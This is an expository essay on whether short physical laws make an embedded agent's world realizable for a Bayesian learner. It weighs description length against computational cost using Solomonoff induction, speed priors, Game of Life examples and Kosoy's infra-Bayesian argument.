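# Do simple physical laws make an embedded agent's world realizable?

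## Realizability, description length and computational cost

In learning theory, a world is realizable for a learner if one of the hypotheses the learner considers from the start describes that world exactly. Bayesian learners begin with probabilities over possible worlds and revise them by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and much of what mathematicians can prove about them depends on assuming realizability. Every animal, person and robot is an embedded agent, meaning a physical part of the world it models and acts on. Realizability is easy to assume for a learner that is outside the thing it studies, such as a statistician observing a series of coin flips, but harder to assume for an embedded agent.

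An embedded agent is smaller than its world, and a complete model of that world would have to contain the agent, including the model itself. In *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of the obstacles to a theory of such agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) take this to mean that the agent's hypotheses don't include the true universe. The laws of physics seem to offer a way out because they look short. In a blog post, *The World of Everyday Experience, In One Equation* (2013), the physicist Sean Carroll fitted the laws behind everyday life on a single slide, with general relativity for gravity and the Standard Model for everything else. According to a news report on his later work, *The quantum field theory on which the everyday world supervenes* (2022), he still defends the idea but says it holds at one level of description. His claim covers only everyday life, and the complete laws may be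 longer. If they also fit on a page, an agent could write down the laws of its universe, although no part of the universe can compute everything that the universe does. Would that agent's prior contain the true world?

Demski and Garrabrant raise the possibility that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still infer the consequences only very approximately. They add that Bayesians do not usually mean this by knowledge, since an ideal Bayesian knows every consequence of its beliefs. Whether simple laws make the world realizable therefore depends on what it takes for a hypothesis to be "in" a prior, because a hypothesis with a short description can still take a lot of computation to run.

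### What realizability buys

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of possible worlds to which it initially gives some probability, and its prior is how it distributes that probability. For example, a learner might consider three biases for a coin, a chance of heads of 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, with a prior of 1/3 on each. It then sees six heads and two tails in eight flips. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of those flips under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. The three hypotheses now have probabilities of about 1%, 26% and 73%, and the learner puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 0.68. If the coin's real bias is 3/4, this world is realizable because the hypothesis class includes it, and more flips will tend to move the learner's probability toward the true hypothesis.

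Game theorists call the same condition a "grain of truth" in the prior. Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) studies players in an infinitely repeated game who start with private beliefs about each other's strategies. The working-paper version requires only that each player give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent has actually chosen. Both players then eventually predict the play accurately.

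A prior that gives the true world probability zero is misspecified. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no evidence can raise that zero. Suppose a learner considers only two possible probabilities of heads for a coin, 1/4 and 3/4, at even odds, and the coin is in fact fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4 and each tail divides them by three, so the odds are always 3 to the power of heads minus tails. With a fair coin, that difference wanders arbitrarily far in both directions and keeps returning to zero. The learner therefore becomes almost certain of 3/4, later almost certain of 1/4, and keeps switching forever. Demski and Garrabrant list such endless oscillation among the possible consequences of losing realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and wrong estimates of hidden quantities.

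The merging-of-opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, applies to any learner with a grain of truth, meaning a positive prior on the true hypothesis. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the theorem in a convenient form. It requires the learner to assign positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, which a grain of truth guarantees. Then, with probability one, the gap between the learner's probabilities and the true ones shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. This happens for all future events at once, including those that no finite record can settle, such as the event that every raven the learner will ever see is black.

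The reason is roughly this. Write $P$ for the true distribution, $w$ for its prior weight and $Q$ for the learner's overall probabilities, which are a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses. Since $P$ is one ingredient of the mixture,

$$Q(x) \ge w\,P(x)$$

for every possible record $x$, and the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ can never rise above $1/w$. For the three coins that ceiling is 3. By the learner's own probabilities the ratio is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one, and a nonnegative martingale settles down to a limit. Once it has settled, new observations no longer separate the truth from the learner's mixture, which can only be because the two now give nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, works through the full proof.

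The theorem sets no limit on how long learning takes, and it can take very long when $w$ is tiny. Its condition is also stronger than some learners need. A learner with a smooth prior over all biases between 0 and 1 gives each exact bias probability zero, so the theorem does not apply to a coin whose bias is exactly 0.65. Yet in QuantEcon's simulation of such a coin, a sceptic who starts out expecting 11% heads and an optimist who expects 89% both converge on 0.65, because both priors put plenty of weight close to it.

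The other common measure is regret, which is how much worse a learner does than the best policy or predictor it is compared with. For prediction, the inequality above bounds regret if a predictor's loss is its surprise, the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened. The learner's total surprise exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is the hypothesis's prior weight. For the three coins, this is 1.6 bits, no matter how many flips there are. The bound holds even if none of the hypotheses is true.

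Choosing actions is harder than predicting, because a bad action can change what happens next. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the standard definitions. The regret of a policy in an environment is its expected loss minus the smallest expected loss that any policy could achieve there. A hypothesis class is learnable if some family of policies has regret that approaches zero in every environment of the class as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. If the class is countable and learnable, and the prior gives every environment in it a nonzero probability, then an agent that minimizes expected loss under that prior will have low regret in each of them.

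Some classes of environments are not learnable. Suppose a class contains an environment where one first move leads irrevocably to Heaven and the other to Hell, and a second environment where the moves are swapped. No policy does well in both, so an agent can have the true world in its prior and still act disastrously. The theorem gives no guarantee for a world outside the class.

### Two ways for a hypothesis to be big

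The description length of a world is the number of bits in the shortest program that generates it, or that generates a probability distribution over what happens in it. For a string of bits $x$ this is the Kolmogorov complexity,

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

where $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. The choice of machine matters little: as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, recall, switching to another one changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. For an agent, the program has to output observations, so the count must also include a bridge rule, the part of the hypothesis that translates the state of the physical world into what this particular agent sees.

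Computational cost, the time and memory that a program takes to run, is not part of the definition of $K$. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey by Nikolay Vereshchagin and Alexander Shen, illustrates this with the program "print $x$", which is about as long as $x$ but runs fast, whereas the shortest program for $x$ may take an enormous time to finish. Theorists call the running time of the shortest program for a string the string's logical depth. *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines* (2019) gives the example of a mathematics book. Every theorem in the book follows from a few initial definitions, so its description length is low, but deriving the book from those definitions takes very long.

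A string can have a short or long description and take little or much computation to produce, and all four combinations are possible. The string 010101… has a short description and takes little computation, since a program of a few instructions prints a million digits of it in a handful of steps per digit.

For a description that is short and costly, the record holders are the "busy beavers", the Turing machines that run longest before halting for a given number of rules. With five rules the winner runs for 47,176,870 steps, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025). With six rules, the champion from June 2025 runs for so many steps that the number would not fit in the universe even as a tower of exponents. On the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, the whole machine takes up 41 characters. Now imagine a hypothesis on which tomorrow's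 observation is whatever that machine has on its tape when it stops. Anyone can write this hypothesis down, and nobody can get a prediction out of it by running it. (Busy beaver hunters know that the machine stops because they found a mathematical shortcut. Running a program is not the only way to learn something about it.)

A less extreme case, and one closer to physics, is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at each step by one fixed rule based on the states of their neighbours. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012), by the physicist Peter Grassberger, considers the successive states of the central cell. The rule and starting row are very easy to describe, but simulating $N$ time steps takes on the order of $N^2$ operations, so a million steps need about a trillion. Grassberger says only that the depth is "presumably" large, and he is right to be cautious, because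 it is hard to rule out a cleverer program that produces the same sequence faster.

A table of a million fair coin flips has a long description but takes little computation to use. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the table can reproduce it, since fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by even ten bits. Looking up an entry, however, takes almost no time. A program that uses the table as the starting row of a cellular automaton and runs it for many steps needs both the million bits and a lot of computation. A universe with short laws and a complex initial state would be of this second kind, so a page of equations does not by itself determine even the world's description length.

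### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s a prior that puts length to work. Feed a universal machine with coin flips in place of a program, and let the prior probability of a string be the chance that the machine's output begins with it:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's prior weight, so a 100-bit hypothesis starts at roughly $2^{-100}$. Every computable distribution gets a positive weight, however small, so the Solomonoff prior has a grain of truth in every computable world.

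No program can compute Solomonoff's predictor exactly. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, attributes this to the list of hypotheses. No procedure can list all the computable distributions and nothing else, so Solomonoff's construction also includes some defective ones, whose probabilities sum to less than one. A program can compute approximations that converge to the predictor's values, but in general there is no computable bound on how long that takes.

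The formula depends on a program's length $|p|$ but not on its running time or memory use. A program that needs longer than the age of the universe to output its first digit gets the same weight as a fast program of the same length. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior instead divides each program's weight by its running time, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as one more bit of length does. This prior is still impractical, since the version that *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) analyses takes doubly exponential time to compute.

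AIXI is Marcus Hutter's agent built on the Solomonoff prior. At each step it considers every program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, given the actions it took. It weights each program by two to the minus its length and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way. AIXI is a clean theoretical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, but no such environment can contain AIXI, because AIXI is itself uncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant call agents that sit outside their environment "dualistic", and they point out that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability.

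An agent with finite hardware may need a hypothesis that is fast to run and feasible to find, as well as ranked highly by Solomonoff's prior. Cryptography shows that a hypothesis can be fast to run but infeasible to find. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of, say, 256 bits into a million bits, so the generator and seed together are a short, fast program for the output. But Finzi and colleagues show that to any observer restricted to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length), the output has almost the maximum possible randomness and almost no learnable structure. Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and cryptographers believe there are. A Bayesian with unlimited computing power would identify the right seed after a few hundred bits of output, while the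 bounded observer can have the same hypothesis on its list and still be guessing each bit at even odds.

A usable hypothesis might have to be short and take little computation to run and to find, but the Solomonoff prior favors only shortness. Simple physical laws are short by assumption, but people disagree about whether the agent must also be able to run them. Some think a short law is enough. Others hold that the true world is excluded from the agent's prior by irreflexivity, which is the agent's inability to include hypotheses that require more computation than it can perform.

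## The case that a short description is enough

Someone who thinks short laws are enough can argue that a short program may generate the whole universe, from its first state onwards. A prior over all programs gives each of them some probability, including this one. The program might take far longer to run than any agent inside the universe could wait, but neither Bayes' rule nor the Solomonoff prior depends on running time.

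### How short a universe could be

Chen (2023), in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, calls the laws of physics "strikingly simple", though he sees no prior reason why they had to be. He treats simplicity as a basic guide for choosing between candidate laws, because the evidence alone never settles the choice. Suppose Einstein's equation governs spacetime. A rival law might permit only the actual spacetime, specifying its every microscopic detail. All the observations anyone will ever make fit both laws, but the rival is in general much more complicated. Einstein's equation is short partly because it has many solutions and leaves open which of them is ours, so a program that generates our universe must also specify the solution.

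Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, assumes that time passes in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describes the state of the universe at each step. Under these assumptions, a program that computes the universe's history needs only the first state and an algorithm that computes each state from the one before.

Both assumptions are substantial, since current physical theories use continuous quantities and an arbitrary real number has infinitely many digits. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber points out that most real numbers have no finite description, because there are only countably many descriptions and uncountably many real numbers. Some do, such as the square root of 17, whose digits a short program can print forever. A continuous universe could therefore have a short description, but only if a short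 program could also generate its starting conditions.

Quantum mechanics raises a further problem because it gives only probabilities for what happens next. The equation for the wave function is short, but on the usual account each measurement has a random outcome, and a complete history has to record all the outcomes. Schmidhuber suggests that the outcomes might come from a pseudorandom generator, in which case a finite program would determine everything that looks like chance. He says quantum physics does not rule this out. If the universe's program is fast as well as short, he expects events such as radioactive decay to follow patterns that nobody has found yet.

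Another way to avoid recording the outcomes is to let all of them happen. Schmidhuber describes a program that runs every possible program by taking turns. It spends every second step on the first program, every second remaining step on the next, and so on, so it eventually computes every computable universe. It is very short, even though almost any single one of those universes has no description much shorter than its own history.

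The physicist Max Tegmark argued for the same conclusion in 2004. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which criticizes his argument, quotes his comparison with the integers, all of which a trivial program can list, although a typical large integer takes many bits to specify. Tegmark also observed that a few equations specify the set of all perfect-fluid solutions to Einstein's equations, but a typical single solution requires a vast amount of initial data.

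These arguments compare a collection of universes with one of its members. They don't show that a single universe can be simpler than its parts unless the whole collection is physically real, as it is in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of one universe. Even then, an agent sees only one branch, so a hypothesis that predicts its observations needs extra bits to specify that branch.

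I think the short-description view has a better answer to the problem of noise, and it doesn't depend on any interpretation of quantum mechanics.

 

A prior can contain probability distributions as well as fixed histories. A million fair coin flips take about a million bits to record, but "each flip is fair" takes only a few. Similarly, a hypothesis can consist of the laws and the odds they give, without the outcomes. It can also replace the exact first state with a short rule that assigns probabilities to possible first states. An agent with this hypothesis predicts only as well as someone who knows the laws and the odds but not how the universe began.

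It is unknown whether even that much has a short description. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) calls it an open question whether a short program generates the universe, and lists Konrad Zuse, Stephen Wolfram and Edward Fredkin among those who believe one does and Seth Lloyd and David Deutsch among those who disagree. Schmidhuber argues that the program is probably short because the universe's history so far has been so regular. But his argument assumes the universal prior, which favours short programs, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that prior. He also notes that no algorithm can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so physicists cannot expect to find the shortest description of the universe. Realizability does not require them to, because the prior gives the program some probability whether or not anyone has found it.

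### Solomonoff's error bound

Suppose, then, that the true distribution over an agent's observations has a description of 10,000 bits, the length of about 1,250 characters of plain text. The Solomonoff prior gives it a weight of at least $2^{-10{,}000}$. This holds for random worlds too. As MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains, the first bits that the universal machine reads can instruct it to use all the later ones as a source of randomness. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the page belongs to a web series by Demski and Garrabrant.)

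A weight of $2^{-10{,}000}$ is minute, but it is enough for a strong guarantee. Let $P$ be the true distribution over a sequence of bits, $M$ the Solomonoff prior and $x_{<t}$ the observations before step $t$. Solomonoff's bound is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t}) - P(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(P).$$

At each step, the error is the difference between the learner's probability that the next bit is 1 and the true probability. The bound limits the expected sum of the squared errors over an infinite sequence.

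The proof starts from the regret bound for Bayesian prediction. If the learner gives the true distribution $P$ a prior weight of $2^{-K(P)}$, its expected total surprise exceeds that of $P$ by at most $K(P)$ bits, or $K(P)\ln 2$ in natural units. By Pinsker's inequality, if the learner's probability is off by $d$ at some step, its expected excess surprise at that step is at least $2d^2$. For example, a learner that gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads has an excess of 0.0204, just above $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$. Summing over the steps and dividing by two gives the bound, which is that the expected total of the squared errors is at most $\frac{1}{2}K(P)\ln 2$.

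For 10,000 bits, the bound is $0.3466 \times 10{,}000$, or about 3,470. The learner can expect to be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 347,000 occasions, however long it observes. Over a billion observations, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.2 percentage points. If the world is deterministic, the learner makes at most 10,000 wrong guesses, because each time it favours the wrong bit it adds at least one bit of surprise, and its total surprise is at most 10,000 bits.

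Early on, the bound guarantees very little. A learner that always answers 50% has a squared error of at most 1/4 per step, so its total error also stays under 3,470 for nearly 14,000 observations. If complicated starting conditions made the description a trillion bits long, this learner would stay within the bound for more than a trillion observations. The world would still be realizable, but an agent with an ordinary lifespan might get nothing from the guarantee.

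The figure of 10,000 bits also depends on the choice of universal machine. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022), the usual response is that different Solomonoff priors converge with more data.

The only fact the proof uses about the true hypothesis is its weight, which depends only on length, so running time does not affect the result. However, the predictor that achieves the bound is uncomputable, so the proof does not show that an agent with finite hardware could do as well.

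### Whether an agent can fit inside its own head

The bound concerns a prior defined from outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent inside the world can hold even one correct hypothesis about it. On the MIRI page, they argue that to model its environment in every detail, the agent would also have to model itself in every detail. That self-model would be as big as the agent, and they write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head". Vanessa Kosoy, who developed a theory of learning for agents without a complete model of their world, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that an agent reasoning about itself cannot have a perfect self-model.

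*Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (adamShimi, 2020), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that a perfect model of the world would have to represent itself, then represent that representation, and so on forever, so no model could be exact. Vladimir Nesov replied in the comments that this sounded like an argument against the existence of quines. A quine is a program that prints its own complete source code, and programmers have written many of them.

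adamShimi then proposed a different wording, on which the agent cannot contain an exact model because it is inside the world "and thus smaller". Nesov objected to exactly those words. A part takes up less space than the whole, but its exact description need not be shorter. Many different programs can behave identically, and their lengths can differ enormously. Suppose an agent runs on a long program $A$, and a much shorter program $A'$ always behaves in the same way. An exact program for the world can use $A'$ wherever the agent appears. The text of $A$ may then be long enough to contain the entire world program, although $A'$ could not contain it. Nesov asks which of the two is smaller in this case, the world or the agent.

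Nesov also conceded that non-realizability is unavoidable in some settings, and that the words "in every detail" matter in Demski and Garrabrant's sentence. If modelling the world in every detail means recording each particle's state separately, Emmy is too small to do it.

A counting argument supports a weaker version of the size claim. An agent with $m$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^m$ states. If the rest of the world holds $n$ bits and $n$ is larger than $m$, the agent has too few states to give each possible world its own description, so it cannot describe most of them exactly. But it needs an exact description only of the world it is in, and if that world is one of the rare compressible ones, the description may fit in its memory.

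Demski and Garrabrant themselves use an example in which a short description is enough. In their "five-and-ten" problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by searching for proofs about what each choice would lead to. The universe is a program of a few lines that calls the agent, and the agent's proofs are about that program. They explain that the agent and the universe can refer to each other through quining. The agent in this example goes wrong for another reason, which is that with enough time to search, it finds a misleading proof and takes the $5.

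### A pattern that describes its whole grid

Conway's Game of Life shows how a small part of a world can store a complete description of it. This cellular automaton runs on a grid of square cells, each live or dead. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. A table for this rule has 18 entries, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours, so 18 bits are enough to write it down.

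Imagine a grid with a million cells on each side. Listing the starting state cell by cell would take a trillion bits. Somewhere in the grid is a large pattern that works as a computer, which is possible in Life because small travelling patterns called gliders can carry signals. The rest of the grid is empty except for 2-by-2 blocks of live cells, which never change, at regular intervals. Part of the computer's memory is a store that holds a text, $T$, with the following contents:

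- the 18-bit rule and the size of the grid;
- the spacing of the blocks;
- the layout of the computer, with the store left blank;
- an instruction to fill the blank store with a copy of the text that contains this instruction.

A reader outside the grid could rebuild the starting state from $T$ by placing the blocks, building the computer with its store blank, and then writing $T$ into the store. The result matches the original in all trillion cells, including those that hold $T$. There is no infinite regress because $T$, like a quine, contains an instruction for making a copy of itself rather than the copy.

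If $T$ is a million bits long and each bit takes a thousand cells to store, the store occupies a billion cells, or a thousandth of the grid. $T$ also has to fit into a store whose size it specifies, but this is easy to arrange because making the store larger hardly lengthens $T$. A number as large as a billion takes only about 30 bits to write down.

Life's rule is deterministic, so $T$ also fixes every later state of the grid, including everything the computer will ever do. The computer still may not be able to announce those states in advance. MIRI gives the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map of the route can be correct. A pattern in the grid could likewise make a forecast wrong by reading it and doing the opposite. The pattern could not make $T$ false, because $T$ contains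 only the rule and the starting state, which determine whatever the pattern does.

The example depends on the starting state being compressible. If coin flips had decided the state of every cell outside the computer, an exact description would almost certainly need close to a trillion bits, more than the computer could store. The computer could still store the rule and the odds for each cell. Together these form a probabilistic hypothesis, which Solomonoff's bound also covers.

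Being small therefore does not by itself prevent an agent from holding an exact description of its world. Another commenter under adamShimi's post, johnswentworth, thought it relatively straightforward to write a world model that includes itself, using the same trick as a quine. But he said he is "too small" to expand the whole model, so he could only work out parts of it as he needed them. He thought the interesting problem was which questions an agent could answer with such a model, and how fast.

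## The case that a simple universe is still too costly to compute

Vanessa Kosoy's objection to the simple-universe reply is about the time it takes to work out what a description of the world predicts. Quines help only with the memory needed to store that description.

Kosoy starts from a common defence of Solomonoff induction, that the universe is simple. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, so a universe generated by a short program cannot contain it. Such a universe could contain a bounded version, which considers only the programs it has time to run. But justifying the bounded version requires assuming that the universe is "simple and cheap", meaning that the program that generates it is short and also takes little computation. Kosoy thinks this assumption is false.

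### From a computing budget to an unrealizable world

Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, made a fuller case in a 2020 post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Together with what she said in the AXRP interview, it comes to this:

1. An agent has a computing budget, meaning a limited number of operations that it can perform between one observation and the next.
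2. To learn from its hypotheses, the agent has to compute what they predict, and it has to do so within the budget.
3. The world contains the agent and may contain other agents with much larger budgets, so computing exactly what the world does takes more operations than the agent can perform.
4. Therefore none of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly, however short the world's laws are.

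This conclusion rests on irreflexivity, the limit that an agent cannot include hypotheses that require more computation than it can perform. Demski and Garrabrant worried that a model of the world would be too big for the agent's head. Kosoy raised almost the reverse worry on AXRP, saying that the agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space because each hypothesis has to take less computation than the agent that works with all of them.

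Suppose an agent performs a million operations per observation and divides them equally among a thousand hypotheses, so each hypothesis gets a thousand operations. An exact model of the world would have to reproduce the agent's own outputs, which took a million operations to compute.

This reasoning has a gap, because the agent might waste computation. If it counts to a billion before every answer, a program that skips the counting can reproduce its answers with much less computation. (Nesov made the same point about length when he imagined a short program that behaves exactly like a long one.) So a world does not necessarily take too much computation just because it contains the agent. The case is stronger if the world also contains other things that compute, such as the agents more complex than the learner that Kosoy and Appel mention.

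Even a computer no more powerful than the agent's can produce an observation that the agent can't compute in time. Suppose a laboratory published a number a year ago, and its computer has been applying a scrambling function to it repeatedly ever since. Tomorrow a screen will show the last digit of the result. A program of a few lines can compute that digit, but an agent that hears of the experiment today, with hardware as fast as the laboratory's, would need a year to run the program and has one day. Cryptographers have functions of this kind with no known shortcut.

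The agent can still write the program down and give it a prior probability. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that an agent has to compute what its hypotheses predict. To apply Bayes' rule to a hypothesis, an agent has to compute how probable that hypothesis made its observations. In the interview, Kosoy said only that the agent has to "somehow work with" its hypotheses. Someone who thinks an agent could learn a law without evaluating it would reject her argument at this step, however much computation the universe takes to run.

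### How far a computer in the Game of Life falls behind

People have built working computers in Conway's Game of Life, so we can measure the slowdown inside a simple world. LifeWiki's *8-bit programmable computer* describes one that Nicolas Loizeau built in 2016. It has eight 8-bit variables, and its 1.57 million live cells lie within a rectangle of 311,607 by 303,995 cells, or almost 95 billion in all. Loizeau's *Building a computer in Conway's game of life* explains that beams of gliders carry the signals and that one instruction, such as adding two numbers, takes 2,003,880 ticks of the grid.

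This machine would take about 3 trillion ticks to forecast its own rectangle one tick ahead, even if it needed only one instruction per live cell, which is far too few. It would also need much more memory, which would add more cells to forecast.

A machine that updates many cells at once does better. In 2006 Brice Due finished a pattern of 2048 by 2048 cells that behaves like a single large Life cell. Copies of it tiled across the plane run a second game of Life. According to *OTCA metapixel*, an encyclopedia entry on the pattern, one tick of the second game takes 35,328 ticks of the first. A grid with a million cells on each side has room for 488 by 488 of these large cells, so it could simulate about one four-millionth of a grid its own size. After a million ticks, the simulation would have reached tick 28.

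If a simulation inside the grid takes $s$ ticks to simulate each tick, then after $n$ ticks it has reached tick $n/s$. It can run ahead of the grid only if $s$ is below 1.

An agent that cares only about the cell in front of it has less to compute, but the computation grows quickly with the length of the forecast. The next state of a cell depends on a 3-by-3 square, its state in two ticks on a 5-by-5 square, and its state in a thousand ticks on a square of about four million cells. Working through those thousand ticks one at a time takes 1.3 billion cell updates. Loizeau's computer would not finish its first instruction within a thousand ticks.

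These figures assume a simulation that goes tick by tick, but shortcuts sometimes exist. Rendell reports in *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* that his pattern, which can run any program, runs in a convenient time in Golly, a Life simulator for ordinary computers. Golly uses an algorithm called Hashlife, which stores what happens to each block of cells and looks up the result when the same block appears again. A computer inside the grid could also use Hashlife, and it would need no computation for blocks that never change. It would gain little in regions that never repeat, some of which may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds the outcome faster than running the process.

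### The universe's own budget

The physicist Seth Lloyd estimates the corresponding figures for the physical universe in *Computational capacity of the universe*. According to a theorem of quantum mechanics, a system with energy $E$ can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ elementary operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applies this limit to all the matter within the cosmic horizon and concludes that the universe can have performed at most $10^{120}$ operations on $10^{90}$ bits since the big bang, or on $10^{120}$ bits if gravity can store information too.

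Lloyd points out that the same numbers are also a minimum for any quantum computer that accurately simulates the universe. A perfect computer made from all the matter in the universe could at best keep pace with it. A computer made from only part of the universe has less energy, so it can perform fewer operations. By Lloyd's formula, a perfect one-kilogram computer running since the big bang would have performed about $10^{68}$ operations, which is too few by a factor of $10^{52}$.

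Real computers are much further off. Lloyd estimated in 2001, erring on the high side, that all the computers people had ever built had performed about $10^{31}$ operations. Even if the total has since grown a trillionfold, it is still short by a factor of $10^{77}$.

An agent doesn't need to simulate everything to predict whether a kettle will boil in the next five minutes, because that depends very little on most of those $10^{90}$ bits. Realizability, however, requires an exact description, which must include even small effects. Lloyd's numbers make it hard to believe that an agent could compute the exact world, but they don't show how well it could do with an approximation.

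### Priors that assume a cheap world

A bounded version of Solomonoff induction is easy to specify. It sets a maximum program length and running time, and for each prediction it runs every program within those limits, discards the ones that contradict the record so far, and weights the rest by two to the minus their length. With limits of 50 bits and a million steps, there are about $2 \times 10^{15}$ programs, and a single prediction can take $2 \times 10^{21}$ steps.

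If this predictor's world contains a screen that displays its answers, reproducing the display takes up to $2 \times 10^{21}$ steps, unless there is a shortcut. But no hypothesis on the predictor's list may take more than a million steps. Raising the limits doesn't help, because the predictor itself then takes more steps too.

Filan and colleagues discuss a more efficient predictor of this kind, which Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. It runs in polynomial time, but its designer must set in advance how much time a hypothesis may take, and it cannot learn some worlds that need slightly more.

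Schmidhuber's speed prior, from *The Speed Prior* (2002), avoids such a cutoff because slow programs lose weight only gradually. Filan and colleagues analyse a close relative with a simpler formula,

$$S(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum is over all programs $p$ that output the string $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the time that $p$ takes to do so. (In Schmidhuber's original, each extra bit of length costs a program twice as much.) All the strings that take longer than $t$ steps to compute share a total prior probability of at most $1/t$. The proof is short. Every program for such a string has its weight divided by more than $t$, and before the division those weights sum to at most one.

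Schmidhuber offers this as a hypothesis about physics. In an article for Serious Science, a website where researchers explain their work, he writes that no physical evidence rules out a finite program that computes the universe's entire history. He assumes that this program is sampled from the speed prior or from a prior that the speed prior dominates. A universe sampled this way probably takes little computation.

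However, the penalty for slowness is milder than it looks. A program that takes $10^{120}$ steps has its weight divided by $10^{120}$, the same penalty as for about 400 extra bits of length. By the regret bound for Bayesian prediction, a learner using the speed prior would incur about 400 extra bits of surprise in a deterministic world that slow, which is negligible over a lifetime of observations. The true penalty could be far larger, since Lloyd's figure is for a quantum computer and a conventional one may need vastly more steps. Even so, the prior gives a slow world positive probability at every finite stage.

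The trouble returns when an agent has to compute the prior. Filan and colleagues' results, together with what is known about the Solomonoff prior, give this comparison:

| Predictor | What it can learn | Time to compute its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior | every computable distribution | no program computes them exactly |
| Filan and colleagues' speed prior | every distribution that a program can estimate in polynomial time | at most doubly exponential, but not polynomial |
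| Schmidhuber's speed prior | deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time; random ones are an open question | at most exponential, but not polynomial |

Filan and colleagues note that each of these predictors succeeds on a class of sequences and therefore lies outside that class. Schmidhuber's version has one advantage, which is that if the sequence it observes is computable in polynomial time, so are its predictions along that sequence, although the exponent of the polynomial goes up by four in the proof. So in a world that takes little computation, learning would also take fairly little, but a world containing the learner would take more than the learning does.

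On Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. Such an agent can only use hypotheses it has the resources to compute, so it gives probability one to the world being that easy to compute, and no evidence can change its mind. Averaging the hypotheses doesn't help, because the agent can compute the average too. The criticism applies exactly to bounded Solomonoff induction. It doesn't apply to the speed prior as defined, which only makes worlds that need a lot of computation improbable, but it does apply to any approximation to the speed prior that stops after a fixed number of steps.

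Kosoy objects that the usual theorems no longer guarantee a good result when there is a false certainty. The false certainty can still be harmless, as the smooth prior over coin biases showed.

### A limit on agents of any size

Some researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, have a related idea called the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is so much bigger than any agent that an agent may do best to keep adapting rather than settle on a final solution. Earlier work limited the agent by hand, for example by capping its memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) instead derives the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its environment.

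Lewandowski and colleagues consider environments, such as the Game of Life, that can run any algorithm and in which every location follows the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood. An agent is a finite collection of cells, some of which hold its inputs and outputs while the rest hold its internal state. They prove that the size of the internal state limits what the agent can do. A larger agent can produce more sequences of inputs and outputs, but no finite agent can produce all of them.

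This proof is about memory and doesn't show that the agent lacks an exact description of its environment. It is consistent with the earlier Life example, in which a text inside the grid described the whole grid. Kosoy needs the further claim that running the exact world takes too much computation.

The same paper proposes a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, called interactivity:

$$I = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}).$$

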